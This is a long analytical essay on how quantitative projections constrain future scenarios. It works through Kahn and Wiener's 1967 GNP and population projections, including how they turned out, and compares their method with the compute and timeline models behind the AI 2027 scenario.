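# The numbers beneath future scenarios, from Kahn and Wiener's GNP projections to AI compute and takeoff models

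## What it means for numbers to constrain a story

Long-range accounts of the future often combine a story about what governments, companies and ordinary people will do with calculated figures, such as those for population, economic output or computing power. *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story about the automation of artificial intelligence research, links to published models of when that automation will happen and how fast progress will be afterwards. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967) accompanies its prose with many pages of tables on population, hours of work and gross national product (GNP, the value of what a country's residents produce in a year).

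Numbers constrain a story when a different figure would have forced a different plot. Otherwise the story would read much the same with other figures or with none. A reader can test both works this way. Would Kahn and Wiener have described a different society if they had assumed half the economic growth? In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an American AI system in February 2027. If the models had put the arrival of such systems in 2035, would the theft have moved to 2035, become some other event, or stayed where it was?

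### The two works

Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's original research arm, and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, in 1961. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) writes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener put their book together from five years of the institute's work on the future, and that a biographer of Kahn later called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology. Kahn and Wiener explained their purpose in an article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus* published shortly before the book. They argued that change had become too fast for past experience to guide public policy well, and that policymakers needed a systematic way to conjecture. Their figures are mostly economic and demographic. One chapter of the book, subtitled "A Quantitative Scenario",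 has thirty-one tables, ranging from the GNP of continents to the weekly hours of American workers. Kahn and Wiener reached such figures by extending trends they expected to last.

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had both worked on AI policy; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material in a livelier style. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over AI research, and it splits near the end into a "race" branch and a "slowdown" branch. The authors found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. In March 2027, for instance, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they otherwise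 would.

Several supplements underlie the story. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the supply of AI computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gives dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Another supplement covers takeoff, the period between the automation of AI research and AI far beyond human ability.

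### Scenario, projection, forecast

A *scenario* is a description of a possible course of events, not necessarily the most likely one. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* similarly defines scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. It answers critics who find scenarios unrealistic by noting that analysts do not use them to predict.

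*AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy, and Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that trying to guess what will actually happen is the central difference between his scenarios and most fiction. But a long, detailed story is unlikely to come true as a whole. If it contains ten independent events, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten occur is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. For a story with dozens of dated events, the chance is far lower. Lifland acknowledged the trade-off on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that the team aimed for the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail.

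A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a range. A *projection* is a claim about what follows if a stated trend or assumption continues. People easily confuse the two. In a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000*, Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 report by an American planning commission that put the US population at 165 million by 1990. The country already had about 190 million people in 1965. The man who organised the report had pointed out that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but Revelle said that "everybody bought his prediction" and ignored this condition. The arithmetic may have been correct, but birth rates did not stay low, and readers had treated a projection as a forecast.

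A projection can also involve judgement. Kahn and Wiener contrasted the economist's "naive" projection, which continues current tendencies, with their own "surprise-free" projection, a baseline in which trends and present expectations continue without major upsets. For world population in 2000, the naive method gave about 7.2 billion and theirs gave 6.4 billion. The difference of about 800 million reflects their judgement about what would happen to the trend.

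Authors can also be unclear about which kind of claim they are making. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future in their book. Muehlhauser quotes this denial but notes that the book contains hundreds of statements he would most naturally read as predictions.

A *parameter* is a number that the modeller sets before running the calculation, such as a growth rate or a threshold. Not all parameters come from measurement. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, warns that only some of its values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". *Sensitivity* is how much a result changes when one parameter changes.

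### Growth and spread

Most of the projections in both works start from compound growth. If a quantity begins at $N_0$ and grows by a fraction $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it stands at

$$N(t) = N_0(1+g)^t.$$

A quantity that grows at a rate $g$ per year doubles in $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ years, which for small rates is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. At 2 per cent a year, it doubles in about 35 years. AI modellers often quote the doubling time directly. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

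Kahn and Wiener's figures for the United States show how much a projection depends on $g$. They put American GNP at about 692 billion dollars in 1965 and wrote that by 2000 it could reach nearly 4,000 billion, or less than 1,500 billion with much lower growth. Solving the formula for $g$ over 35 years gives about 5.1 per cent a year for the high figure and 2.2 per cent for the low one. This difference of about three percentage points makes the final economy about 2.7 times as large.

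The growth rate $g$ can depend on which part of the past an analyst extrapolates. In *Forecasting the Future*, Kahn imagines a country that has grown at 2 per cent for a long period and at 6 per cent for the past ten years. An analyst could extend the long trend or the recent one, or take an average, such as 4 per cent. Over 35 years, the economy would grow by a factor of 2.0 at 2 per cent, 3.9 at 4 per cent and 7.7 at 6 per cent. Kahn thought the choice should depend on what had caused the change in growth. He conceded that an analyst can usually find a rationalisation for whichever baseline he picks, though he added that the rationalisation often turns out to be justified. The numbers constrain a story less when the modeller can freely choose the baseline, because that gives him a fairly free choice of result.

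The formula also assumes that $g$ is constant. Kahn expected many curves to rise exponentially for a while and then flatten. The AI Futures Project prefers a *superexponential* curve for the length of task that AI systems can complete, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. All of these curves can fit the same few data points and still produce very different forecasts.

So far each calculation has produced one number. A modeller who is unsure of the parameters can instead produce a *probability distribution*, which shows how likely the different possible results are. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the modeller repeats the calculation many times, with parameters drawn at random each time from plausible ranges, and counts how often each result occurs.

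A distribution has no single "best guess". In an invented example, an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with the remaining 45 per cent spread thinly over later years. The most likely single year, the *mode*, is 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the event doesn't happen that year. The *median*, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is 2030. *AI 2027* added a note to its page in November 2025 to clarify that 2027 had been the team's modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

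Real distributions can be much wider. In the AI Futures Project's post, Lifland's overall view was that AI had a 10 per cent chance of fully automating coding by mid-2027, a 50 per cent chance by mid-2032, and a 90 per cent chance by 2085. A writer has to pick one year for a story, but could pick almost any year in nearly six decades and stay within that range.

### Three ways of joining figures to prose

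A writer can set a model's parameters, run it, and then write events that fit the date or quantity it produces. The result can limit the plot, but only on matters that the model's variables cover. For example, a projection of GNP and population gives income per head but leaves open who governs the country. A writer who already knows which growth rate leads to which story may also choose the rate to get the story she wants, which would weaken the constraint.

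She can also write first and quantify afterwards. Numbers added this way are often decoration, but they can still constrain the story. Suppose the plot calls for a company to run a million copies of some machine, and she later calculates that all the factories in the world could supply only a tenth of them. The number constrains the story if she cuts the scene, but not if she keeps looking for a higher estimate of factory output until the scene fits.

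A writer can also revise the story and the numbers against each other. She takes a quantity from the draft, calculates a different one, changes the draft, and then finds that the new draft includes a factor the model lacked. *AI 2027* was written period by period, then scrapped and written again, which left room for this kind of revision. After several rounds, it may be impossible to say whether the story or the numbers came first in the work as a whole, even if the order is clear for a particular figure.

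All three procedures can produce a story and a model that agree, so the agreement a reader sees in the finished work is poor evidence that the model constrained the story.

### Four tests of constraint

Kahn and Wiener wrote that variables such as population and GNP, and their growth rates, "tend both to furnish and to constrain the possibilities for any society". This claim is about societies. A poor country, for example, cannot pay for what a rich one can. Whether a figure constrained the person writing about the society is a separate question, and the answer depends little on whether the figure was right. Anyone who planned schools around the 1935 population projection would have been tightly constrained by a number that turned out to be badly wrong.

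The four tests below are original to this report and do not come from Kahn and Wiener or *AI 2027*. They work best when applied to one number and one event at a time.

The test of *order* is whether the author set the number before writing the event it supports. Dated drafts are the best evidence, and the authors' recollections also help. Publication dates help less, since a story and its supplements may appear on the same day.

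*Use* concerns whether the calculation produces the figure shown, which anyone with the formula and the parameters can check. A mismatch can be justified. Lifland's model gave late 2030 as its median for the automation of coding, and he moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and omissions in the model. Anyone who then publishes 2032 should tell readers that it is a judgement informed by a calculation.

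*Revision* is the test of whether the story changes when the number does. The model and the story can differ in how sensitive they are to that change. A small change in a growth rate may move a model's date by ten years while the author leaves every scene as it was. The best evidence is a second edition, or a later model whose results the author accepts.

*Exclusion* tests whether the number rules out any plot. A number passes if someone can name a story that the author might have wanted to tell but could not have told with that number in place. If nobody can, the number is compatible with any story, no matter how early the author set it or how carefully she calculated it.

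An invented example shows how the tests apply. A planner wants to write a scenario about a town with 40,000 people in 2025 and a reservoir that can supply 80,000. Before drafting anything, she takes the growth rate from the town's records, 3 per cent a year. At that rate the population doubles in a little over 23 years, so she sets the first water rationing in 2048. Then a new census puts growth at 2 per cent. The population now takes 35 years to double, so she moves the rationing to 2060. By then the mayor who was to impose it has retired, and her successor, who has different allies, must do it instead. The planner had the growth rate before she wrote the event, calculated the date from it, and changed the plot when the rate changed. The rate also limited how early she could set a shortage without adding another cause, such as a drought or a broken dam. Even at 3 per cent, the town has only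 about 54,000 people in 2035, so a shortage that year would have needed one.

The same scenario mentions that the town's rationing app handles 300,000 messages a day. The planner added that figure without any calculation after she had finished the chapter, because she thought the paragraph needed a number. She could make it 30,000 or a million without changing any other sentence, and it would not have ruled out any story about the town.

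## How Kahn and Wiener projected population, GNP and productivity

Kahn and Wiener's economic projections start in 1965. Their article in *Toward the Year 2000*, "The Next Thirty-Three Years", puts the US population that year at about 195 million and GNP per head, by the United Nations' definition, at about $3,560. The projections are in 1965 dollars, so the growth excludes inflation. The thirty-three years in the title run from the article's publication in 1967, but the GNP projections cover the thirty-five years from 1965 to 2000.

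Kahn and Wiener first listed thirteen long-term trends they expected to continue, including urbanisation, rising affluence and the spread of education. They also grouped the century's main events into thirty-three-year periods to see which combinations produced something new. Then they projected measurable variables, such as population, literacy, GNP and energy. Because they had already listed continuous economic growth as a trend likely to last, they only had to estimate how fast economies would grow.

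### Ranges for ten countries

The article's main chart plots GNP against population, both on logarithmic scales. It shows ten countries, each with a circle for 1965 and an ellipse for 2000. The ellipse covers what Kahn and Wiener called "a range of reasonable uncertainty", so its top and bottom work as high and low variants.

Projected GNP for the United States ranges from less than 1,500 billion dollars to nearly 4,000 billion. For West Germany, it ranges from 316 billion to 732 billion, with 525 billion in the middle. A difference of about 2.4 percentage points in annual growth produces the West German spread over thirty-five years. As their best estimate for the United States, Kahn and Wiener chose a GNP close to the top of the range, together with fairly moderate population growth.

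The article's high case for the United States has a GNP of 4,000 billion dollars and an income of more than 15,000 dollars a head, which implies a population of about 267 million. But a separate table in the article gives the country 320 million people in 2000. With that population, the same GNP comes to 12,500 dollars a head. Combining the income from the chart with the population from the table therefore mixes two different cases.

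That separate table sorts the world into economic groups. The group populations add up to 6,265 million, slightly less than the article's world total of 6.4 billion. The table below takes five countries from it and adds the incomes that the article gives for the mid-1960s. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, show the smallest GNP that would put a country of that size in its class and the yearly growth in GNP per head needed to get there in thirty-five years.

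| Country | GNP per head, mid-1960s | Population in 2000 (millions) | Class in 2000 | Smallest GNP for the class (billions) | Growth per head needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3,560 | 320 | Visibly post-industrial | $1,280 | 0.3% |
| Japan | under $1,000 | 120 | Visibly post-industrial | $480 | over 4.0% |
| Soviet Union | about $1,500 | 350 | Early post-industrial | $1,400 | 2.8% |
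| India | $50 to $200 | 1,000 | Partially industrialised | $200 | 0 to 4.0% |
| China | $50 to $200 | 1,300 | Partially industrialised | $260 | 0 to 4.0% |

The growth rate matters much more for some of these countries than for others. Japan starts at 1,000 dollars a head and reaches about 3,950 dollars at 4 per cent growth a year. At 3 per cent it reaches only 2,800, which is well inside the class below. The United States was so close to the post-industrial line in 1965 that almost any growth would take it across.

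### Thirty-three years of compounding

Over thirty-three years, an economy of 100 billion dollars would grow to about 270 billion at 3 per cent a year, 360 billion at 4 per cent and 1,270 billion at 8 per cent.

Kahn and Wiener cited precedents even for the 8 per cent rate. They wrote that several economies with Chinese cultures outside China seemed able to sustain it, and that Russia had averaged 8 per cent from 1890 to 1914, excluding the years of its war with Japan. Carrying such a rate forward for a third of a century requires a further assumption.

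An error in the starting figure affects the projection less than an error in the growth rate. If a statistician measures a country's GNP 10 per cent too low, the projection for the final year is also 10 per cent too low, whatever the growth rate. If the starting figure is right but the modeller uses 3 per cent growth where 4 would have been correct, the projection is 27 per cent too low. Changing the length of the projection also matters less, because two extra years at 4 per cent growth add only about 8 per cent to the result.

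For income per head, the modeller also needs a rate of population growth. If GNP grows at a rate $g$ and population at a rate $n$, GNP per head grows each year by

$$\frac{1+g}{1+n}-1.$$

If a country's GNP grows at 4 per cent a year and its population at 2.5 per cent, income per head rises by a factor of 1.6 over thirty-three years. If its population grows at 1.5 per cent instead, the factor is 2.2. Cutting population growth by one percentage point therefore raises income per head about as much as adding one point to GNP growth.

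Kahn and Wiener drew backward-sloping ellipses for India and China because they thought each country was more likely to achieve high GNP growth if it could limit its population. Since higher GNPs go with smaller populations in these ellipses, the range of incomes per head is wider than the range of GNPs. Kahn and Wiener also treated the differences in projected GNP between India, Italy and Canada as insignificant. With 1,000 million Indians and 40 million Canadians, equal GNPs would leave the average Indian with a twenty-fifth of the average Canadian's income.

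Kahn and Wiener gave a narrower range for U.S. population than for U.S. GNP. National population projections may deserve less trust than that narrower range suggests. Kahn wrote in *Forecasting the Future* that few analysts had succeeded in projecting the populations of individual countries twenty or thirty years ahead.

Bruce Russett, an international relations scholar at Yale, used the same arithmetic for a gloomier purpose in a 1968 essay for the *Virginia Quarterly Review*. He assumed that income per head would grow at 3 per cent a year until 2000 in both poor and rich countries. Poor countries would rise from about 100 dollars a head to at most 275, and rich countries from about 2,000 to 5,500. The rich would remain twenty times richer, but the gap would widen from 1,900 dollars to more than 5,000, even though both groups grew at the same rate. Russett had put recent growth in the richest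 countries at about 4 per cent, which would have taken them above 7,000 dollars and made the gap larger than he projected.

### Workers, hours and output per hour

A modeller can guess the growth rate of GNP directly or build it up from its parts. The second approach starts from an identity:

$$Y = L \times H \times P.$$

Here $Y$ is output, $L$ is the number of workers, $H$ is the average hours each works per year, and $P$ is output per hour, the usual measure of labour productivity. For small changes, the growth rate of output is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the other three. If the workforce grows by 1.5 per cent a year, hours fall by 0.5 per cent and output per hour rises by 3 per cent, GNP grows by about 4 per cent.

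*The Year 2000* has separate tables for the American population by age, the labour force by age and sex, the share of each group in work, and weekly hours in selected industries. The number of workers is the easiest part of a GNP projection, because everyone who would be over thirty-three in 2000 had already been born when the book appeared. Hours depend on what people want and what employers and unions agree on. Most of the uncertainty about GNP comes from productivity, which depends on investment, skills and inventions that may not exist yet.

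In Kahn and Wiener's high and low projections for the United States, the productivity growth needed to reach a given GNP depends on how many hours people work. For illustration, suppose the workforce grows in proportion to the population, which rises from 195 million to 320 million. If working hours stay the same, output per hour must rise by about 3.7 per cent a year to produce a GNP of 4,000 billion dollars, and by only 0.8 per cent a year to produce 1,500 billion. If hours fall by a quarter, equivalent to moving from a forty-hour week to a thirty-hour one, the required rates rise to about 4.5 and 1.6 per cent.

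A writer who accepts 3.7 per cent productivity growth can therefore project a GNP of 4,000 billion dollars or a thirty-hour week, but not both, because the shorter week would reduce GNP to 3,000 billion. The calculation does not show which Americans would prefer, and a writer could make a plausible case for either.

Productivity figures can also be evidence against a claim about the present. In a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000*, Daniel P. Moynihan recalled the fear of automation in 1961, when American unemployment was very high. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics said their productivity figures showed no sign of a wholesale loss of jobs, and Moynihan thought events had proved them right. Their reasoning follows from the identity, since output per hour would have to jump if machines were replacing workers on a huge scale while output held up.

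### Sorting countries by income

Kahn and Wiener used GNP per head to divide the countries of 2000 into five classes.

| Class | GNP per head, 1965 dollars |
|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 50 to 200 |
| Partially industrialised | 200 to 600 |
| Industrial | 600 to perhaps 1,500 |
| Mass-consumption | perhaps 1,500 to something over 4,000 |
| Post-industrial | something over 4,000 to 16,000 |

Kahn and Wiener gave a historical basis for the first boundary. Citing Keynes and others, they wrote that no large society had produced more than the equivalent of 200 dollars a head until the last two or three centuries. They compared the industrial class with America between the wars or Europe after the Second World War. They used the term "post-industrial", taken from the sociologist Daniel Bell, for a society in which most people work in services, income has an effective floor, and businesses are no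 longer the main source of innovation.

Income alone does not determine a country's class. Japan had less than 1,000 dollars a head, which made it industrial by the table, but Kahn and Wiener thought it already looked like a mass-consumption society. They thought the Soviet Union, with about 1,500 dollars, was still far from being one. They expected 4,000 dollars to be enough for Britain or Scandinavia to become post-industrial. The Soviet Union, West Germany and the United States would need more because of their ambitions for world power, traditions of striving or expectations of affluence, but the article does not say how much more.

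This vagueness matters most for the United States. If GNP per head grew at the 4.2 per cent a year needed to reach 15,000 dollars, it would pass 4,000 dollars in 1968. At 1 per cent a year, it would do so around 1977 and reach about 5,000 dollars by 2000. Since it passes 4,000 dollars before 2000 at either rate, that threshold cannot show whether the country would be post-industrial by then. A higher threshold might, but without a stated value nobody can check whether the country would fall below it in the low variant.

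Comparing incomes in dollars causes another problem because, as Russett pointed out in the VQR essay, a dollar bought two or three times as much of life's necessities in a poor farming country as in a rich urban one. An income of 200 dollars in the poor country could buy as much food and shelter as 400 to 600 dollars in the rich one, a difference about as wide as the whole partially industrialised class. Converting incomes to dollars can therefore move a poor country up or down the table without any change in how its people live. Kahn and Wiener called their ranking of countries "rather impressionistic" and said they would not defend the exact order.

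### What "surprise-free" leaves out

The article lists the upsets that the surprise-free projection leaves out for the established nations, including invasion, revolution, famine, depression, economic stagnation and a China growing at 10 per cent a year. The ellipses therefore show uncertainty about growth in a fairly calm world, and the full uncertainty about GNP in 2000 was wider.

A single upset can have a large effect. An economy that grows at 4 per cent a year for thirty-three years becomes 3.6 times as large, but if it stands still for ten of those years, it becomes only 2.5 times as large.

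Kahn and Wiener left out depressions because they believed that capitalist and Communist governments alike, with the possible exception of China's, were learning how to keep their economies stable and growing. They wrote that they would not be so sanguine about the future if the years since the Second World War had swung between boom and slump as the interwar years had. Russett's essay made a similar assumption about rich countries, barring a world war. Kahn and Wiener's view of governments is an argument for giving the post-war decades more weight than earlier ones, and their growth rate is only as reliable as that argument. If they had believed that the post-war boom came mostly from reconstruction, they would have had good reason to choose a lower rate.

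Kahn and Wiener used broadly the same growth figures for every version of the future in the article. Besides their baseline, the "Standard World", they described eight variations whose politics ranged from close cooperation between nations to widespread disorder. They admitted that one might expect a cooperative world to grow faster than a disorderly one, but said this was not inevitable, and assumed more or less sustained growth in every case. *The Shape of Tomorrow*, a review in *Time*, described the book's scenarios as trends "projected in every conceivable direction", which fits their politics better than their economics. If much the same GNP figures can accompany both cooperation and disorder, they are little help to a writer choosing between the two.

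### Kahn's defence of extrapolation

Kahn considered simple extrapolation and historical examples the two most important ways to study the future, but he insisted that an extrapolation treat the rate of innovation as part of the trend. Suppose output per hour has risen by 3 per cent a year for fifty years, first because of electric motors, then better factories, then computers. Someone who projects the same growth forward assumes that new inventions will keep arriving and raising productivity about as fast as before, but doesn't need to name them.

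An engineer who adds up the improvements he can foresee will often get a lower figure than he would by extending the trend, because he can't count what nobody has thought of yet. Kahn believed this made experts too pessimistic. He argued that if they knew how people would do something in the future, they would do it that way now, and because they don't know, they doubt that anyone will manage it. He said it was a matter of record that journalists and social commentators had often made better forecasts than skilled scientists and engineers by extending a trend, but he gave no examples or count.

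The argument is stronger for totals than for particular inventions. GNP draws on thousands of improvements, so a disappointment in one industry can cancel out a success in another. By the same argument, adding the expected benefits of new inventions to the trend would count them twice. Kahn and Wiener's article lists one hundred likely innovations but does not estimate how much any of them would contribute to GNP growth.

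But a trend that includes innovation can still run into arithmetic limits. *The Year 2000* has a chart on GNP and research spending titled "Failure of Naive Extrapolation". For example, if a hypothetical country spends 3 per cent of its GNP on research, and research spending grows by 10 per cent a year while GNP grows by 4 per cent, research will take up the whole of GNP in a little over sixty years. One of the two trends has to change before then, but the modeller cannot work out when from past growth rates alone. Kahn accepted this in general terms, writing that an analyst must examine the forces behind a trend and decide whether they will continue to operate as they have.

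### Judgements that look like trends

When an analyst has to decide which forces will continue, the growth rate depends partly on his judgement. A smooth line on a chart can hide this because the part based on records looks the same as the part based on opinion.

Bell, who chaired the commission for which Kahn and Wiener wrote their article, raised this problem in a discussion in *Toward the Year 2000*, though he was talking about forecasting in general and not about their figures. He said that most forecasting simply extrapolated past series, and that he and his colleagues in Futuribles, a Paris project on the future, had come to distrust this for anything but "the barest kind of baseline". Population forecasters gave high, middle and low figures under different assumptions, but somebody then had to judge which assumptions were relevant. Kahn and Wiener made this kind of judgement when they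 put their best estimate for American GNP near the top of its range.

Revelle asked whether anyone had tested social and economic models by "hindcast", running them on the past to see whether they would have predicted what followed. Kahn and Wiener tried an informal version of this. They considered what a surprise-free projection might have looked like in 1900 and in 1933, then listed what happened next, including two world wars, the Great Depression, the rise of Communism and Fascism, and decolonisation. They concluded that probably no individual or research group would have predicted most of it. This is a serious admission, because their own projection leaves out war and depression. They thought it very likely that the next thirty-three years would also bring many surprises.

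They were just as open about how they had chosen among possible futures. Over such a long period, they wrote, no course of events may seem more likely than another, so anyone who wants to explore predictions must "to some extent 'make them up.'" They compared the difficulty to that of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal heaps of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Fred Charles Iklé used the same example in the next article of the issue to warn about predictions that people make only to escape indecision. He argued that such a prediction has to invent a difference between the alternatives where none is visible, and he thought it often better to admit that a choice is random.

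That criticism applies more to the choice of a political future than to the GNP figures, for which Kahn and Wiener at least had a base year and some record of past growth. But they attached no probability to the ellipses, so "reasonable" uncertainty could mean a range that would contain the true figure half the time or nine times in ten. In *Introduction to World Economic Development*, Kahn later described another book's conclusions as the results of "our studies and considered judgments" and denied that they came from wishful thinking or ideology. In 1967 he and Wiener had suggested that a sceptical reader could use the surprise-free projection mainly as a norm to compare other futures with and to disagree with. A sceptic who preferred 3 per cent growth to their 5.1 per cent could put that rate into the same formula and get an American GNP of about 1,950 billion dollars in 2000, less than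 half their high figure.

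## What the projections fixed in Kahn and Wiener's account, and how they turned out

The sceptic who assumed 3 per cent growth would have come close. American output grew by about 3.3 per cent a year after inflation between 1965 and 2000, according to the national accounts. Applied to Kahn and Wiener's starting figure of 692 billion dollars, that rate gives roughly 2,200 billion in 1965 dollars. (The accounts now mainly use gross domestic product rather than GNP, but for the United States the two differ by less than 1 per cent.) This is within their range of 1,500 to 4,000 billion, but far below their best estimate, which was near the top. The 2000 census counted 281 million Americans, so income per head was about 7,800 dollars, roughly half the figure in the high projection.

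### Population was the easier number

| Figure for 2000 | Projected | Recorded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, UN in 1958 | 6.28 billion | 6.06 billion | 4% too high |
| World population, Kahn and Wiener | 6.4 billion | 6.06 billion | 6% too high |
| World population, "naive" method | 7.2 billion | 6.06 billion | 19% too high |
| US population, Kahn and Wiener's table | 320 million | 281 million | 14% too high |
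| Japanese population, same table | 120 million | 127 million (1999) | 5% too low |
| US GNP, high figure, 1965 dollars | 4,000 billion | about 2,200 billion | about 80% too high |

The world total of 6.06 billion is the United Nations' 1998 estimate for 2000, which the National Academies' *The Accuracy of Past Projections* compares with the UN's older forecasts. The Japanese figure comes from the World Bank, as reproduced in PBEC's *World Development Indicators*.

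Kahn and Wiener were right to reject the naive projection. World population grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 1950 to 1975 and by 1.6 per cent from 1975 to 2000, according to DeLong, and over twenty-five years that slowdown leaves about 7 per cent fewer people. But a UN projection made nine years earlier was slightly more accurate than theirs. The UN's later revisions did not steadily improve. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, lists its medium projections for 2000 as 6.13 billion in 1963, 6.49 billion in 1968 and 6.25 billion in 1973, of which the first was the most accurate.

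Population is easier to project than GNP because populations turn over slowly. Keyfitz expected more than half the people of 2000 to be born after 1975, so most of them did not exist when Kahn and Wiener wrote, but many of their parents did. A woman who had a child at twenty-five in 1990 was already two years old in 1967, and a census could count her. GNP in 1990 also depended on investments and inventions that nobody could count in 1967. The National Academies add that some errors cancel out in a world population total, since forecasters guess too high for some countries and too low for others.

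Single countries lack that protection. In the UN and World Bank projections that the National Academies examined, the average error for a country was 17 per cent at thirty years, though it was only 4 per cent at twenty years for countries of more than 100 million people. Kahn and Wiener's 14 per cent error for the United States is therefore a rather poor result for so large a country. The likely cause is the birth rate. Keyfitz notes that Americans had more than 4 million babies a year in the 1950s and only a little over 3 million in the 1970s. Kahn and Wiener's high income figure implies an alternative population of 267 million, which turned out 5 per cent too low.

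### The working week in a post-industrial society

*The Year 2000* describes a leisure-oriented version of the post-industrial United States in which people work 1,100 hours a year, at seven and a half hours a day, four days a week, thirty-nine weeks a year. The claim that Americans could work so little depends on output per hour. The book bases its claim that their society would be post-industrial on income per head, with a threshold of something over 4,000 dollars.

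According to the OECD, Americans still worked about 1,800 hours a year in 2000. If everyone had cut back to 1,100 hours and output per hour had stayed the same, GNP would have fallen to about $1,340 billion, or $4,800 per person, which is still above the threshold and a third more than in 1965. So growth much slower than Kahn and Wiener expected was enough to permit the leisure they described, but people mostly took the gains as income. The projection left open both that choice and how evenly the country would share the free time.

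The income figure does badly on the test of revision, because halving it would not have changed the label or the description. The boundary was loose too. In *The Year 2000*, a recorded lecture at Tufts University that shares the book's title, Kahn started the post-industrial range at roughly 5,000 dollars a head instead of something over 4,000, and changed nothing else in the picture. The order of work also suggests that the figure did not constrain the scenario, since Kahn and Wiener had listed rising affluence as a continuing trend, and had Bell's term for where it led, before they calculated how rich anyone would be.

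Kahn and Wiener's growth rates allowed for an America with little work in 2000, but not for one in which money problems had disappeared. Kahn told his audience that about half of the two hundred or so people then writing on post-industrial culture were really describing this second, "post-economic" kind. He associated it with incomes of 50,000 to 200,000 dollars a head and thought it at least a century away. He doubted that the problems would disappear even then, and imagined a family that felt deprived because it couldn't find the billion dollars for a holiday on Uranus. To reach even the lower figure by 2000, American income per head would have had to grow by 7.8 per cent a year. In Kahn and Wiener's high case, it grows by 4.2 per cent a year and reaches that figure around 2029.

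### The gap between rich and poor countries

In his lecture, Kahn also described how a friend writing a speech for President Johnson had to weaken its central pledge to fit the arithmetic. Her first draft pledged to eliminate the gap between rich and poor by the end of the century. No programme could come near that, so she tried pledging to decrease the gap, and then to stop it increasing, but no programme could do either. She ended up promising to decrease the rate at which the gap increases. Kahn called this perfectly accurate, but asked whether anyone in the hall would die on the barricades for it.

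Russett's figures show why the earlier drafts failed. Suppose poor countries start at 100 dollars a head and rich ones at 2,000, and the rich grow at 3 per cent a year for thirty-three years, reaching 5,300. If the poor grow at 8 per cent, the highest rate for which Kahn and Wiener cited precedents, they reach about 1,270, and the gap still widens from 1,900 dollars to about 4,000. To hold the gap at 1,900, income per head in the poor countries would have to rise by more than 11 per cent a year. The conclusion that the gap would widen passes the test of exclusion more clearly than anything else in Kahn and Wiener's economics, because it holds at any growth rate they could have defended.

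It depends on measuring the gap by subtraction, though. In the same example, the ratio of rich to poor incomes falls from twenty to about four, so the gap narrows dramatically when measured as a ratio. The growth rates don't determine which measure is better.

Kahn preferred a different goal, tripling income per head in the poor countries by 2000. For India he had in mind a rise from about 100 dollars to about 350, which requires growth of 3.9 per cent a year. At 1.5 per cent India would have reached only about 160. He himself raised the objection that this would only move India from one intolerable income to another, since his listeners regarded Latin America, at about 350 dollars, as intolerably poor. He replied that people compare themselves with their fathers, brothers and neighbours, and hardly ever with Americans. That may be true, but it is a claim about psychology that GNP figures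 cannot support.

The table left much about the world in 2000 open to interpretation, as Kahn's summary in the lecture shows. He expected 20 per cent of people to live in post-industrial cultures, 10 per cent in mass-consumption ones and 10 per cent at the European living standards of his day. Half would live roughly as Latin Americans then did, and a hard core of 10 per cent would remain poor. He said these percentages could be described as an island of wealth in a sea of misery, but he preferred to say that 90 per cent of humanity had broken through the barrier.

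In the commission's discussion, printed in *Toward the Year 2000*, Revelle was less hopeful about India than Kahn. He thought Indians would probably be somewhat worse off in thirty-five years, socially, economically and physically. He pointed to Chile, which might have looked like another Sweden in 1930 but had an income of about 400 dollars a head by 1965. India's income per head a little more than doubled in constant prices between 1967 and 2000. This was well short of Kahn's target, but also far from the decline Revelle expected.

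The wide gap between rich and poor countries lasted. Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, put the difference between the United States and Africa, the poorest region, at twenty to one, the ratio Russett had used in 1968. The World Bank's figures for 1999, in PBEC's table, are 32,230 dollars a head for Japan and 780 for China. American prices had risen a little more than fourfold since 1965, so these come to about 7,500 and 180 in 1965 dollars. In Kahn and Wiener's classes, Japan is therefore post-industrial, as projected. China was projected to be partially industrialised, but it falls just short of the 200 dollars required and counts as pre-industrial, even though it was exporting manufactured goods to the whole world that year. China is misclassified mostly because market exchange rates understate what people in poor countries can buy, as Russett had warned.

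### One growth rate and a book about Japan

Kirkus's review of *The Year 2000* (1967), headed *Toward the Year 2000*, lists Japan, Brazil, Mexico and India as the book's new great powers. In 1970 Kahn published a book about Japan, *The Emerging Japanese Superstate*. Time's review of it, *Terra Incognita*, describes economic extrapolations from post-war industrial growth and a prediction, only slightly hedged, that Japan would have the world's largest GNP sometime around 2000. The reviewer found the extrapolations unconvincing.

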